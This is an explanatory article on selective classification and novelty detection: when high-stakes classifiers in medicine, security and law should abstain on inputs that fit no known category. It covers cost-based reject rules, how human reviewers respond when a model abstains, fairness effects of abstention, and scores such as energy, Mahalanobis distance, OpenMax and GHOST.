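# When high-stakes classifiers should abstain on inputs that fit no existing category

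## What it means for an input to fit no category

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list, called its taxonomy. It learns the categories from examples that people have labelled. Developers have built classifiers that identify the disease in a photograph of skin, the family of a malicious program, or the area of law that a complaint concerns. Classifiers keep encountering diseases, attacks and legal disputes that fit no category in their taxonomy, and an ordinary classifier assigns each of them a category anyway. A classifier can instead abstain, which means returning no category and passing the case to a person or another procedure. Several branches of machine learning and statistics study when a classifier should abstain, a question that matters most where a wrong category can lead to needless surgery, a missed intrusion or a lost legal claim.

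In a 2019 contest, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) asked teams to build classifiers for eight diagnoses, including ordinary moles, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The task description (ISIC, 2019) also listed a ninth label, "None of the others", for which ISIC supplied no training images. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 25 best algorithms classified an average of 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma. Across all the conditions missing from the training data, mainly scars and benign inflammation, the algorithms labelled 47% of the images as cancer. A clinic acting on those results would have ordered many needless biopsies. The algorithms gave the ninth label to only 11% of these images, about what random guessing among nine labels would achieve.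 Dermatologists who labelled a sample of the test images also found these conditions difficult, getting 26% right, compared with 6% for the algorithms. Combalia and colleagues suspect that colour explains much of the confusion, since scars and basal cell carcinomas are both pink.

### Why an ordinary classifier always picks something

Most such classifiers are neural networks, and *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sets out the usual path from image to answer. The network turns the image into a list of numbers called features, then combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each known category (a category in the taxonomy for which it had training examples). Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A last step called softmax converts them into shares:

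share of category i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of category i, K is the number of known categories, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z.

Suppose a network has three diagnoses, and a photograph of a scar produces logits of 2 for basal cell carcinoma, 1 for benign keratosis and 0 for melanoma. Softmax takes the exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A second photograph with logits of −3, −4 and −5 scores much lower on every diagnosis but has the same shares, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The shares always add up to 100%, so at least one of the three must be a third or more. Even if all three logits were equal, a program that reports the largest share would still report a diagnosis.

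*Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which deals with radio signals, notes that making the shares add up to one is reasonable only if the listed categories cover every possibility. Developers can add an "other" category and train it on whatever extra examples they can find. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) accept this approach for things developers can anticipate, but point out that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown.

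A simpler fix is to withhold the answer when the largest share is low. Bendale and Boult found that this helps somewhat, but they regard it as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown categories. *COVID-19 detection and heatmap generation in chest x-ray images* describes a model trained only on X-rays of COVID-19 and healthy lungs. It recognised 97% of the COVID-19 images and 98% of the healthy ones, but it also labelled 85% of images of other lung conditions as COVID-19. Requiring 90% confidence before accepting that label reduced the 85% to 56%, but it also reduced recognition of real COVID-19 cases from 97% to 83%.

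### Four reasons an input may be hard

A low share, or any other sign of trouble, is not enough to identify the problem. The input may be ambiguous, fitting two or more known categories about equally well. It may be a poor or unusual example of a known category. It may also belong to a known but rare category, or to a new one that was absent from the taxonomy when the classifier was trained. In the table, the security examples of a changed family and a new family are based on *FARM* (2026), a framework for classifying Windows malware. The other two security examples and all the legal ones are invented.

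| Reason | Medicine | Security | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A growth on the border between mole and melanoma | A program that steals passwords and also encrypts the disk for ransom | A caretaker loses a job and the flat that came with it: employment or housing? |
| Poor or unusual example | A melanoma without pigment | A known malware family whose behaviour has changed | An ordinary wage claim in a barely legible scan |
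| Rare known category | Dermatofibroma, a benign growth with few training images | A known family of which analysts hold a dozen samples | A marine salvage claim, with five earlier cases on file |
| New category | A scar, when the taxonomy has no entry for scars | A family absent from the training data | A dispute over a lost cryptocurrency wallet, in a taxonomy from 2005 |

The reasons call for different remedies. Where two categories overlap, more training data may not help. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that the measurements may lack the information needed to tell the categories apart, so a further test on the patient would help more than another thousand photographs. The skin contest left out borderline growths. Unusual examples have a correct answer on the list, but classifiers often miss it. The 25 best skin algorithms recognised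 71% of pigmented melanomas and 46% of unpigmented ones. Rare categories mostly need more examples. In the same contest, moles made up over half of the training images, as *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* notes, while dermatofibromas and vascular lesions had fewer than 300 each. For an input from a new category, every answer on the list is wrong, even with a good photograph and a well-trained network.

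Hendrickx and colleagues recognise two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and category, and novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar from the training data. Novel inputs include the output of a broken sensor as well as a newly emerged kind of case. A system that measures dissimilarity may therefore flag both a blurred photograph of a mole and a new disease, and may miss a scar that looks like a carcinoma.

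### Measuring a classifier that can abstain

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the standard definition of a selective classifier in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. It is a pair (h, g), in which h is an ordinary classifier and g assigns each input x a confidence score. The system returns h(x) when g(x) is at least a chosen threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Ten invented cases, in order of confidence, show how coverage and selective risk change with τ.

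| Case | Confidence | True category | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | known | right |
| 2 | 0.95 | known | right |
| 3 | 0.93 | new | wrong |
| 4 | 0.90 | known | right |
| 5 | 0.86 | known | right |
| 6 | 0.81 | known | wrong |
| 7 | 0.74 | known | right |
| 8 | 0.62 | new | wrong |
| 9 | 0.55 | known | right |
| 10 | 0.41 | new | wrong |

If the system answers every case, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 4 in 10, or 40%. With a threshold of 0.70, it answers cases 1 to 7 and gets two wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2 in 7, about 29%. It correctly abstains on cases 8 and 10, which belong to new categories. But it also withholds a correct answer in case 9, which is a false abstention, and gives case 3 a known name, which is a missed novelty. At 0.85, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduces coverage to 40% and increases selective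 risk to 25%, because the system withholds another correct answer but still makes its confident mistake in case 3. Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. On these ten cases, the ideal system would make no mistakes until coverage passed 60%.

Selective risk includes every wrong answer, whatever its cause. To measure only the detection of new categories, researchers use a novelty score, a number meant to be higher when the input belongs to no known category. They report its AUROC, the probability that a random input from a new category scores higher than a random input from a known one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the novelty score in the table is one minus the confidence. The three new cases and seven known ones make 21 pairs. Case 3 scores higher than two of the known cases, case 8 higher than six,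 and case 10 higher than all seven, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a change that improves selective risk can worsen AUROC. In case 6, the input belongs to a known category, but the classifier picks the wrong one. A score that gave this case the lowest confidence would lower selective risk at some thresholds, but it would also lower the AUROC because it would rank a known case as more novel than the new ones.

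None of these figures reflect new categories that the test set leaves out. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* evaluated a later system on the 2019 contest images but excluded images of conditions the system was not trained on, because it could give only eight diagnoses. This removed 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter.

### Two ways the world can differ from the training data

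Semantic shift occurs when new categories appear. Covariate shift occurs when inputs look different but their correct categories stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier should make no prediction for the new inputs under semantic shift, whereas researchers usually want it to keep giving the right answers under covariate shift. Usage of these terms varies. *FARM* calls the arrival of new malware families label drift, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, allows new categories to count as a form of covariate shift.

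Both kinds of difficulty appear in the skin contest, though not in pure form, because the two main hospitals also supplied training images. Combalia and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over categories so that each counts equally. The median entry scored 68% on the tidier Vienna images. On the Barcelona images, chosen to resemble everyday practice, it scored 49% without the untrained conditions and 42% with them. New categories look like the smaller problem partly because the averaging gives all the untrained conditions together one ninth of the weight, although they made up a quarter of the test images.

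### Where the methods came from

Work on abstention began with machines for reading text. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with introducing rejection into classification, and in 1970 Chow derived the optimal tradeoff between errors and rejections. That theory suits ambiguous inputs because it weighs the known categories against each other. Novelty detection grew out of the statistics of outliers, an interest that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces to 1969. A novelty detector only has to determine whether an input belongs with the training data, and does not need to sort the known cases. Open-set recognition, which Scheirer and colleagues formalised in 2013, requires a classifier to sort the known inputs correctly and flag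 the rest. Their central idea was open space risk, the risk of labelling an input that lies far from any known training example, although Bendale and Boult observe that the definition does not specify how to measure "far". Out-of-distribution detection, a term that Yang and colleagues date to 2017, has much the same goal and largely uses deep networks.

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers test their methods, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). An open-set test typically hides some categories of a single dataset, such as by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten. Out-of-distribution tests often use a different dataset. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on digits, tested it on pictures of clothing and obtained an AUROC of 0.97, but the network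 still assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing. A new disease will rarely differ from known ones as much as clothing differs from digits, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a method will recognize new diseases in a hospital.

Hiding a digit also imitates only one kind of new category, the kind that already exists but is missing from the training set, as scars were in the skin contest. Developers can repair such an omission by collecting images, and the winning team tried to do so with outside pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts. *From Hume to Wuhan*, by contrast, considers models for respiratory disease built before December 2019, when no one could have collected an image of COVID-19. Its signs on X-rays and CT scans overlapped with those of other viral infections, so a model could easily mistake it for a familiar disease. Doctors who had not yet heard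 of COVID-19 made the same mistake and diagnosed colds or measles. If a classifier had abstained in those first weeks and passed the case to a clinician, the clinician might have had no name for the disease either.

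## Deciding whether the classifier should abstain

Abstaining makes sense when passing a case on would lead to a smaller loss, on average, than answering it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when the probability that each answer is right is known. The rule is simple to derive once the losses are given, but it doesn't cover new categories or what happens after the classifier abstains.

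### Comparing an answer with a review

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 units, a review costs 5, and review always settles the case. If the classifier's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. The classifier should therefore abstain when

100 × (1 − p) > 5, which means p < 95%.

If an error cost only 20, the threshold would fall to 75%. The estimate of p can be inexact as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs a fifth as much as an error, where the classifier should answer whenever p is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, a classifier that reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time would answer at an average cost of 10, twice the cost of a review. *Multiple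 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

Chow's rule also takes for granted that the right answer is in the taxonomy. To drop that assumption, let q be the chance that the input belongs to a new category, and let p be the chance that the answer is right if it does not. Suppose a missed novelty costs 500, since a patient with an unlisted disease may receive the wrong treatment for months. The average cost of answering is now

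(1 − q) × (1 − p) × 100 + q × 500.

At 99% confidence this comes to 1 + 499q, which exceeds the review cost of 5 once q passes 4/499, or about 0.8%. At 97% confidence, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Even if the classifier were certain which known category fitted best, it should abstain once q passed 1%.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved the general version of this rule. The classifier should abstain when

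r(x) + (M − N) × [π / (1 − π)] × g(x) > K.

Here r(x) is the expected cost of a wrong answer if the input x is from a known category, M is the cost of a missed novelty, and N and K are the costs of reviewing a new case and a known one. The share of inputs that are new is π, and the likelihood ratio g(x) is how many times more common inputs like x are among new cases than among known ones. If one input in a thousand is new, the classifier in the example should abstain at 99% confidence when g(x) is above about 8. If π is zero, the middle term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule.

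Confidence alone cannot replace this sum. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar rule and proves that a fixed confidence threshold can give arbitrarily bad decisions when categories are missing from training. For example, suppose there are three known categories, and one input has a one-in-three chance of belonging to each. A second input has a 1% chance of belonging to each and a 97% chance of belonging to a new category. A classifier that divides its confidence among the known categories reports one third for each category on both inputs, so a confidence threshold treats them the same way.

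Franc and colleagues concede that the costs are hard to state in practice, partly because they come in different units. A hospital, for example, would have to put a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time on the same scale. Developers can instead set a minimum share of known inputs that the classifier must answer and a maximum share of new inputs that it may answer, then minimise errors within those limits. The best rule still adds an ambiguity term to a novelty term, so developers need both terms even if they don't specify costs.

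### When review does not settle the case

The review cost of 5 assumes that a competent reviewer is available, recognises a new category, and replies before the delay causes harm. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| What happens in review | With q = 0, abstain below | At 99% confidence, abstain once q passes |
|---|---|---|
| Review settles every case | 95% | 0.8% |
| Reviewer gets 3% of known cases wrong | 92% | 1.4% |
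| Reviewer misfiles half of new cases | 95% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer misfiles all new cases | 95% | never |
| Delay adds a cost of 20 | 75% | 4.8% |

A reviewer who misfiles every new case eliminates the benefit of detecting novelty, because the 500 units are lost either way. Real reviewers often misfile some of them, as the dermatologists in the skin contest and the first doctors to see COVID-19 did. But a doctor who notices that a case does not fit can order another test or isolate the patient even without naming the disease. A confident wrong label would discourage these steps.

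In some decisions no reviewer has better information than the model. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examined predictions of loan default and reoffending, and observed that a person who takes over from the model has no more information about the future than it has. Reviewers may also find the same inputs hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to spot animals in wildlife photographs on which a model had abstained. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66% of the images the model would have classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it would have got wrong, which is about chance. The photographs came from familiar categories, so inputs from a new category could be harder still.

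Delay matters most where harm builds up by the minute. If a program has begun encrypting a company's files, an analyst's careful verdict the next morning is worth very little. A tenant facing eviction may miss a filing deadline while a legal help service decides which area of law applies. When delay does enough harm, a doubtful answer now is better than a good one later, so the classifier should not abstain even on inputs that are quite likely to be new.

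### How people behave when told that a model abstained

Researchers often estimate the value of abstaining by combining a model's answers with decisions people made earlier without a model. This assumes that people would decide the same way if they knew a model had abstained.

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption by varying whether participants saw the model's prediction and a notice that it had abstained. Participants who saw neither were right 58.4% of the time. The notice alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people looked harder at images they took to be difficult. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy overall. When the model was wrong, people shown only its prediction were right 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

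A newer study of clinicians is less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them, and each disease had its own treatment. Clinicians handled three cases alone and six with a model. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all of the model's predictions or to have those likely to mislead replaced with a notice that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only those potentially misleading predictions.

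| | No model | All predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in this condition. They also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which gave the model an unrealistic advantage because it withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. The harm therefore came from how clinicians responded, and a real system would also make mistakes about when to abstain.

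When the model showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The model still showed its predictions for the other diseases, which may have drawn attention to those, whereas the model in the wildlife study had only one prediction to withhold. Experience might help, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the groups. A hospital filling in the table of review errors should measure them with reviewers who know that the model has abstained.

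### The work that reaches reviewers

The strongest practical argument for abstaining is that it can make the remaining answers much more reliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract, then tested them together on 5,909 images with different resolutions from the training images. This tested a covariate shift, not new categories. Accuracy was 68% across all the images and 85% on the quarter with the most certain predictions.

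Most of that gain came from normal images. Among the 1,477 images it answered, the system recognised 98.5% of the normal ones and 61% of the abnormal ones, compared with 42% or 46% of abnormal ones when it answered every image (the paper gives both figures). These rates imply that about 1,140 of the answers were "normal" and roughly 200 of those were wrong. The other 4,432 images went to reviewers, including around four fifths of all the abnormal ones. The abnormal images sent to reviewers were also harder on average, since the system tended to answer on obvious findings such as polyps and abstain on mild ulcerative colitis, which experts grade inconsistently. Because nearly one in five "normal" answers missed an abnormality, those answers are a poor basis for leaving images unread, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out confident normal cases.

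Abstaining creates far less work for people when the classifier already handles ordinary cases well. Bondi and colleagues set their wildlife model to abstain on 1% of images. They estimated that people would then check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take about 3 hours instead of 302.

A full queue also raises the cost of each review. Suppose reviewers have no spare time, and the least urgent case in their queue would cost 45 if the classifier answered it. Replacing that case with another is worthwhile only if the other would cost more than 45 for the classifier to answer. The effective cost of a review has risen from 5 to 45, and with q at zero the classifier should answer at any confidence above 55%. Narasimhan and colleagues include this limit in their version of the rule by capping the share of inputs on which the classifier may abstain. A hospital that keeps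 the threshold at 95% during an epidemic, when its radiologists are busiest, may only move the cases its classifier would get wrong into a backlog.

### Whose cases the classifier passes on

A single total of the losses doesn't show who bears them. When a classifier abstains on a scan, the hospital pays for a radiologist's time, but if it classifies the scan and misses a disease, the patient suffers. A lender may lose little when an applicant waits a month, while the applicant loses the flat the loan was for. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions could deliberately abstain on people they would prefer not to serve, using uncertainty as a pretext.

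Abstaining can unintentionally widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers answered fewer inputs, but accuracy for the group that started lowest rose less or even fell. On a language task, answering only half the inputs raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a task that involved recognising hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

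This happens when a classifier is confident in its wrong answers. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube, and then it confidently misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, many of whom may be undiagnosed. A confidence threshold removes low-confidence answers first, even if they are correct. Suppose a classifier gives 60 correct low-confidence answers and 40 wrong high-confidence answers for a group of 100 patients. Abstaining on 30 of the low-confidence answers reduces accuracy on the rest from 60% to 43%. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group once they had trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate on all of them. That training requires group labels, and developers cannot label a group they have not thought of.

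*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that some fairness criteria cannot always be met if a classifier has to answer every input, so abstaining may sometimes be necessary for fairness. It also cites methods that balance abstention across groups, but objects that researchers usually check only broad groups and miss smaller subgroups within them. Abstention rates are not always uneven across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicting how students would answer mathematics questions abstained on 19–22% of cases in every gender category. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, which the researchers attribute to harder questions and do not regard as unfair.

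Whether an uneven abstention rate is unfair depends partly on what happens to the people whose cases the classifier passes to a human. Sargeant and colleagues point out that applicants with thin or patchy credit histories, often from groups that lenders once excluded, are more likely to receive uncertain predictions. Abstaining sends them to a slower manual process that depends more on the individual loan officer, while other applicants get quick and consistent treatment. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can count as a legal detriment under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. The same could happen with new categories if developers drew up the taxonomy from cases in which some groups rarely appeared.

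### Alternatives to abstaining

A classifier that cannot safely choose one category may still return something useful. The table shows how five options apply to a photograph of a scar when the taxonomy has no entry for scars.

| Response | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set of candidate categories | "Basal cell carcinoma or benign keratosis" | Every candidate is wrong |
| "Other" category | "None of the others" | The classifier must still recognise that the scar is unfamiliar |
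| Provisional answer with a warning | "Basal cell carcinoma, uncertain" | The doctor may follow the wrong answer |
| Cautious default action | Arrange an examination before any surgery | The default has its own costs |
| Broader parent category | "Skin abnormality" | Someone still has to identify the condition |

A set of candidate categories is useful for an ambiguous input because the doctor can choose a test that distinguishes between them. If the input fits no existing category, a set helps only if it can be empty, and returning an empty set is another way of abstaining. Labeling the input "other" is also abstaining in effect, provided that a person examines the case. Without that review, the label only keeps the case out of the wrong category.

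Sargeant and colleagues prefer a provisional answer with a warning, at least on legal grounds, because everyone's case goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps whatever information the prediction contains. They acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. The wildlife experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, since showing people an uncertain prediction could reduce their accuracy even when they were also told that the model had abstained, though Bondi and colleagues do not expect this result to hold for every task or level of expertise. The choice may depend on how often the withheld predictions are right. A prediction that is right 70% of the time is useful to a loan officer, but a doctor whose patient has a new disease loses nothing by not seeing the name of a known one.

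When time is short, a cautious default can protect people during the review. A security system might suspend an unfamiliar program, and a legal help service might file a general claim before the deadline and determine its category later. This works when the default does little harm and can be reversed. Suspending a suspicious program on an office laptop usually meets both conditions, but suspending one that controls a ventilator could seriously harm the patient.

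A classifier with a broader category doesn't have to name a disease that is missing from its taxonomy. For *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021), Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues at Google trained a system on about 250,000 X-rays from India to decide only whether an image was normal or abnormal. They removed all known tuberculosis cases from the training data, which also contained no COVID-19 cases. They tested whether the system gave higher abnormality scores to patients with these diseases than to patients without them. The AUROC was 0.95 and 0.97 on two tuberculosis datasets, but only 0.68 and 0.65 on two COVID-19 datasets.

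The COVID-19 result understates the system's performance because it counts flagging other diseases as an error. Between a quarter and a third of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality on their X-rays. The system separated abnormal images from normal ones in the same datasets with an AUROC of 0.86. The system's practical value still depended heavily on the setting. With thresholds chosen to miss few cases, it caught 97% and 91% of COVID-19 patients but flagged at least 90% of all the images. In a simulation in which radiologists read the flagged images first, their urgent workload fell by about 40% on the tuberculosis datasets and by 5–10% on the COVID-19 datasets.

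Tuberculosis usually leaves visible signs that resemble other abnormalities, so the system could flag it without having learned to recognise it. Many COVID-19 patients, however, have normal chest X-rays. The label "normal" describes these images accurately, but a doctor who took it to mean that the patient was healthy would miss the disease.

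## Scores that measure how well an input fits the known categories

The best abstention rule depends on how much more common an input is among new cases than among known ones. Developers with no examples of new cases cannot estimate that ratio directly, so they substitute a novelty score. Many scores work on an existing network without changing it, which avoids slow and expensive retraining (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Some scores use only the logits, while others use the features from which the network computes them.

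### Scores from the logits

The oldest score is the largest softmax share, and a low share suggests that the input fits no known category. In the earlier softmax example, one photograph had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the other had logits of −3, −4 and −5, but the largest share was 67% for both. Using the maximum logit as the score separates them, because it is 2 for the first and −3 for the second. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends this score because inputs from new categories tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and softmax cancels much of that difference.

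Energy, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines all the logits:

energy = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The two inputs have energies of −2.41 and 2.59, and the second input's higher energy suggests that it is novel. The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy is usually close to the maximum logit with its sign reversed. This approximation is least accurate when several categories have large logits. The three scores are linked because the logarithm of the largest share equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For the first input, that is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, so the largest share is exp(−0.41), or about 67%.

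### Scores from distances

A distance score compares an input's features f with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance from category k is

d_k = √[(f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)]

where μ_k is the category's centre, the average of its training features, and Σ is a matrix describing how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing the gap on each feature by that feature's standard deviation, then squaring, adding and taking the square root. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest centre.

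A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the closest training example, or to the tenth or fiftieth closest so that one odd example matters less. It suits categories that form several clusters. If a disease looks different on light and dark skin, the centre of its category may fall in an empty region between the two groups. An input there would have a small Mahalanobis distance but no close neighbours.

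In an invented example, a network has three features and two categories, carcinoma and mole. The first two features are the carcinoma and mole logits. The third is a fibrous texture that does not affect the logits, because it does not help separate the two categories. Carcinomas centre on (8, 0, 0) and moles on (0, 8, 0), with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 1 along the three features.

| Photograph | Features | Largest share | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
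|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth midway between the categories | (6, 6, 0) | 50% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Faint carcinoma | (4, 0, 0) | 98% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Scar | (8, 0, 5) | 99.97% | 8 | 5.0 |

The least familiar photograph differs by score. The largest share is lowest for the growth because its two logits are equal. The maximum logit is lowest for the faint carcinoma because all its signals are weak. The distance is greatest for the scar because only this score uses texture. Distance would fail on a new disease whose features all matched those of carcinoma. The maximum logit would have been the best choice if the faint image had shown the new disease.

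### OpenMax and the edges of a category

A distance that is ordinary for a varied category may be extreme for a uniform one. Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, to model the outlying examples of each category separately. It works as follows:

1. For each category, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. This average is the category's centre.
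2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the centre, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20. The choice of curve comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample.
3. For a new input at distance d, use the curve to estimate the probability that it is an outlier: F(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ). The fit supplies τ, λ and κ.
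4. Rank the categories by logit. For each of the top α, move part of the logit to an added "unknown" category. The category ranked i loses the fraction F(d) × (α − i)/α.
5. Apply softmax to all the categories, including "unknown". Abstain if "unknown" has the largest share or if the largest share is too low.

When α is 10, the top logit is 10 and the outlier probability is 0.9, OpenMax moves 8.1 of that logit to "unknown" and leaves 1.9 with the known category. The final check for a low share is still necessary because a close relative of a known category can have similar logits. Bendale and Boult's example is an unfamiliar shark that resembles a hammerhead. OpenMax would also miss the scar in the table, because it measures distances between logits and the scar's logits match the carcinoma centre exactly.

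Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 images from other categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on the largest share, a gain of about 4%. It did especially well on the artificial images, which made up half of the unfamiliar ones, so the gain on real new categories is less certain. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report that OpenMax was less effective than some simple baselines in later large-scale tests. They add that a single mislabelled image can dominate a curve fitted to so few extreme examples.

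### Unequal effects on known categories

GHOST, the method that Rabinowitz and colleagues propose, uses all the correctly classified training examples instead of only the extremes. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature in every category. For a new input, it takes the predicted category and computes

s = Σ |f_j − μ_j| / σ_j  and  score = maximum logit / s

where the sum runs over all the features. A low score suggests novelty. The three photographs in the example score 1.5, 2.0 and 1.6, so a threshold of 1.8 would answer the faint carcinoma and abstain on the growth and the scar.

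Rabinowitz and colleagues also examined how a single threshold affects different known categories. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories, and took images of new categories from NINCO, a dataset built to exclude ImageNet objects. For each method, they set the threshold so that the network answered 10% of the new images, then measured the share of each known category's images that the network still answered correctly. The last column below gives the standard deviation of those shares divided by their average, so zero would mean that the share was the same for every category.

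| Score | AUROC | Variation between known categories |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Largest share | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Maximum logit | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| NNGuide | 0.55 | 2.18 |

NNGuide, which multiplies the network's confidence by the input's similarity to training examples, led a public ranking at the time. Suppose the network correctly answered 60% of images in the average category. With a variation of 0.45, it would correctly answer only 33% in a category one standard deviation below average. In a hospital, patients with one disease might usually get an answer while most patients with another went to review, and neither AUROC nor overall coverage would show this difference.

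Some of this inequality comes from the classifier itself, which is less accurate on some categories even when it never abstains. GHOST mostly keeps the inequality near that level, whereas the other scores add to it as the threshold becomes stricter. Its advantage depends on features that follow a bell curve within each category. About 3% of the feature distributions failed a test of this assumption in the two main networks, but 8% failed in DenseNet-121, an older network on which GHOST performed poorly. GHOST also did no better than the largest share on two scene datasets with one of the main networks. Those datasets contain objects from known ImageNet categories, so they are weak evidence against it.

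### Whether a more accurate classifier detects novelty better

By 2021 researchers had developed many elaborate detection methods, often without reporting how accurately their classifiers labelled known inputs. Vaze and colleagues found that this accuracy explained much of the difference in detection results. Its correlation with AUROC was 0.95 across the standard small benchmarks. On one benchmark with 20 known and 180 new categories, longer training and other standard improvements raised the AUROC of the largest softmax probability from 0.58 to 0.83. The maximum logit also reached 0.83, while the best specialised method published until then had reached 0.79.

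Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks also produce more realistic probabilities, which makes low confidence a better warning. This explanation assumes that new categories produce low confidence, but they often do not. The correlation between accuracy and detection of new categories was also weaker on ImageNet. Across different network designs, it was 0.88 for new categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones, although it was nearly perfect within a single family of networks.

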